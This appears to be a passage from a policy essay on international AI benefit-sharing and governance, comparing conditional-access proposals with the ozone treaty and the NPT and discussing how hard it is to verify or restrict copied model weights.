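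Dennis and colleagues want some help to be unconditional. They think funders could immediately start paying for internet infrastructure and AI applications in fields such as health and farming, because the risks are low. Some sharing also protects the giver. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions to prevent collisions, and sharing defensive cyber tools could similarly stop an attack before it spreads across borders.

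Their report describes ways a bargain could fail. Subsidies might become unnecessary because prices were falling fast, although in early 2025 moderate use of an advanced model through a developer's paid service still cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. A powerful country could also use the promise of access to force unrelated concessions, or withdraw access once the recipient depends on it. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June 2026 makes this last risk much less hypothetical.

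Other proposals balance safety and access differently. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible international body that would bring useful AI to people whom private developers neglect. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty organisation that would share the benefits of advanced AI among its members, partly so that a global moratorium on other development would be effective. *Sharing the AI Windfall* is addressed to the US government and says Washington could offer money or monitored access to unreleased models in exchange for agreements it wants. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that rivalry between the United States and China already influences who gets AI's benefits, and it would influence such offers too.

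The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) draws on several existing agencies. It cites as good examples the IAEA's combination of inspection and assistance, and the World Health Organization's system for reporting outbreaks and coordinating the response. It proposes that developers of leading models assess frontier risks and that development banks set up special AI funds. It also suggests debt relief for countries that meet preset development targets, which a government could earn without reporting any AI incidents.

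| Arrangement | What developing countries get | What they do in return | If the help does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Extra costs, training and more time | Phase out chemicals and report data | They can notify the other members, which pauses non-compliance proceedings |
| NPT | A promise of civilian nuclear technology | Forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections | No comparable protection |
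| Dennis and colleagues' conditional access | AI or a share of its benefits | Join safety agreements | Accountability mechanisms that governments still have to design |
| World Internet Conference | Funds, training and possible debt relief | Meet development targets, for the debt relief | Public reviews that affect governments' reputations |

The last column matters most to a country such as Togo. Togo cannot punish the United States or China for breaking a promise, so it needs something like the ozone treaty's rule, which excuses a poor country from blame as long as it has not received the help it was promised.

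### Counting uranium, copying weights

Frontier AI resembles the ozone problem in that a few companies make most of the product, but it differs in the availability of substitutes. A refrigerator can keep food cold with a different gas, and its owner may never notice the change, but a general-purpose model has no harmless equivalent that does everything else equally well. The skill that lets a model repair a bank's software also helps it break into it, and Fable 5's safeguards did not fully separate the two uses.

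Nuclear inspections would work even less well for AI models. Inspectors can discover that plutonium has left a store by weighing what remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard drive. Atmospheric stations can detect HFC-23 from a distance, but no instrument can detect a copied model that way.

Chips are easier to count than model weights, which is one reason the United States controls their export. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check whether customers are using shared computing power to train a high-risk model. This could expose a large training run, but probably not a criminal using a model that somebody else had trained. Governments can withdraw cloud access far more easily than they can take back a reactor, so they can enforce conditions on access, but they can also use the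 threat of withdrawal to coerce.

The ozone treaty's trade ban would be hard to copy as well. It worked because the main producers joined, which left outsiders with few places to buy. If an American-led alliance withheld its models from non-members, those countries would be pushed towards Chinese models, which anyone can download. Unless China joined, access to a model would be a weak reason for most countries to accept inspections or costly rules.

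Help with using models would be a stronger offer. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), from the United Nations University, notes that people without data, computing power and technical skill may be unable to use even an openly licensed AI system.

### Terms worth copying

Different duties for different countries could work well in an AI agreement, provided that governments do not base them on national income alone. China counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol. If frontier safety rules exempted the same countries, they would not cover Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, whose models people use around the world. The strictest duties should apply to any company that builds a frontier model, wherever it is based.

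Extra time also makes sense for only some duties. A small country might need ten years to build a good testing institute, but its citizens should not have to wait that long for the right to appeal when software cancels their food rations, and running an appeals office doesn't require frontier expertise.

An AI agreement could use the ozone fund's rule about incremental costs to decide what richer countries should pay for. If the agreement required every government to receive incident warnings, test important imported systems and report serious failures, a fund could pay for this work. If each of the 144 countries helped by the ozone fund employed four people to do it at $40,000 a year, their salaries would total about $23 million annually, a tenth of the ozone fund's new annual budget. Testing and equipment would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of data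 centres.

Donors would also have a selfish reason to keep paying. An office in Lomé that reports a new kind of AI fraud helps protect banks in Paris, so its funding would be easier to defend than funding for the IAEA's cancer projects. Governments should still agree several years ahead on the share each will pay. The proposed UN fund for AI capacity would rely on voluntary contributions, and the IAEA's experience suggests that many governments would give nothing.

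Countries should get this help in return for sending reports, answering warnings and letting outsiders check the results. Making the help depend on buying American chips or voting with China would give governments a reason to leave whenever a rival offered more. If a government stopped cooperating, the others could withhold new computing power or access to a dangerous model but keep funding medical tests and emergency warnings, much as the Security Council spared Iran's hospitals.
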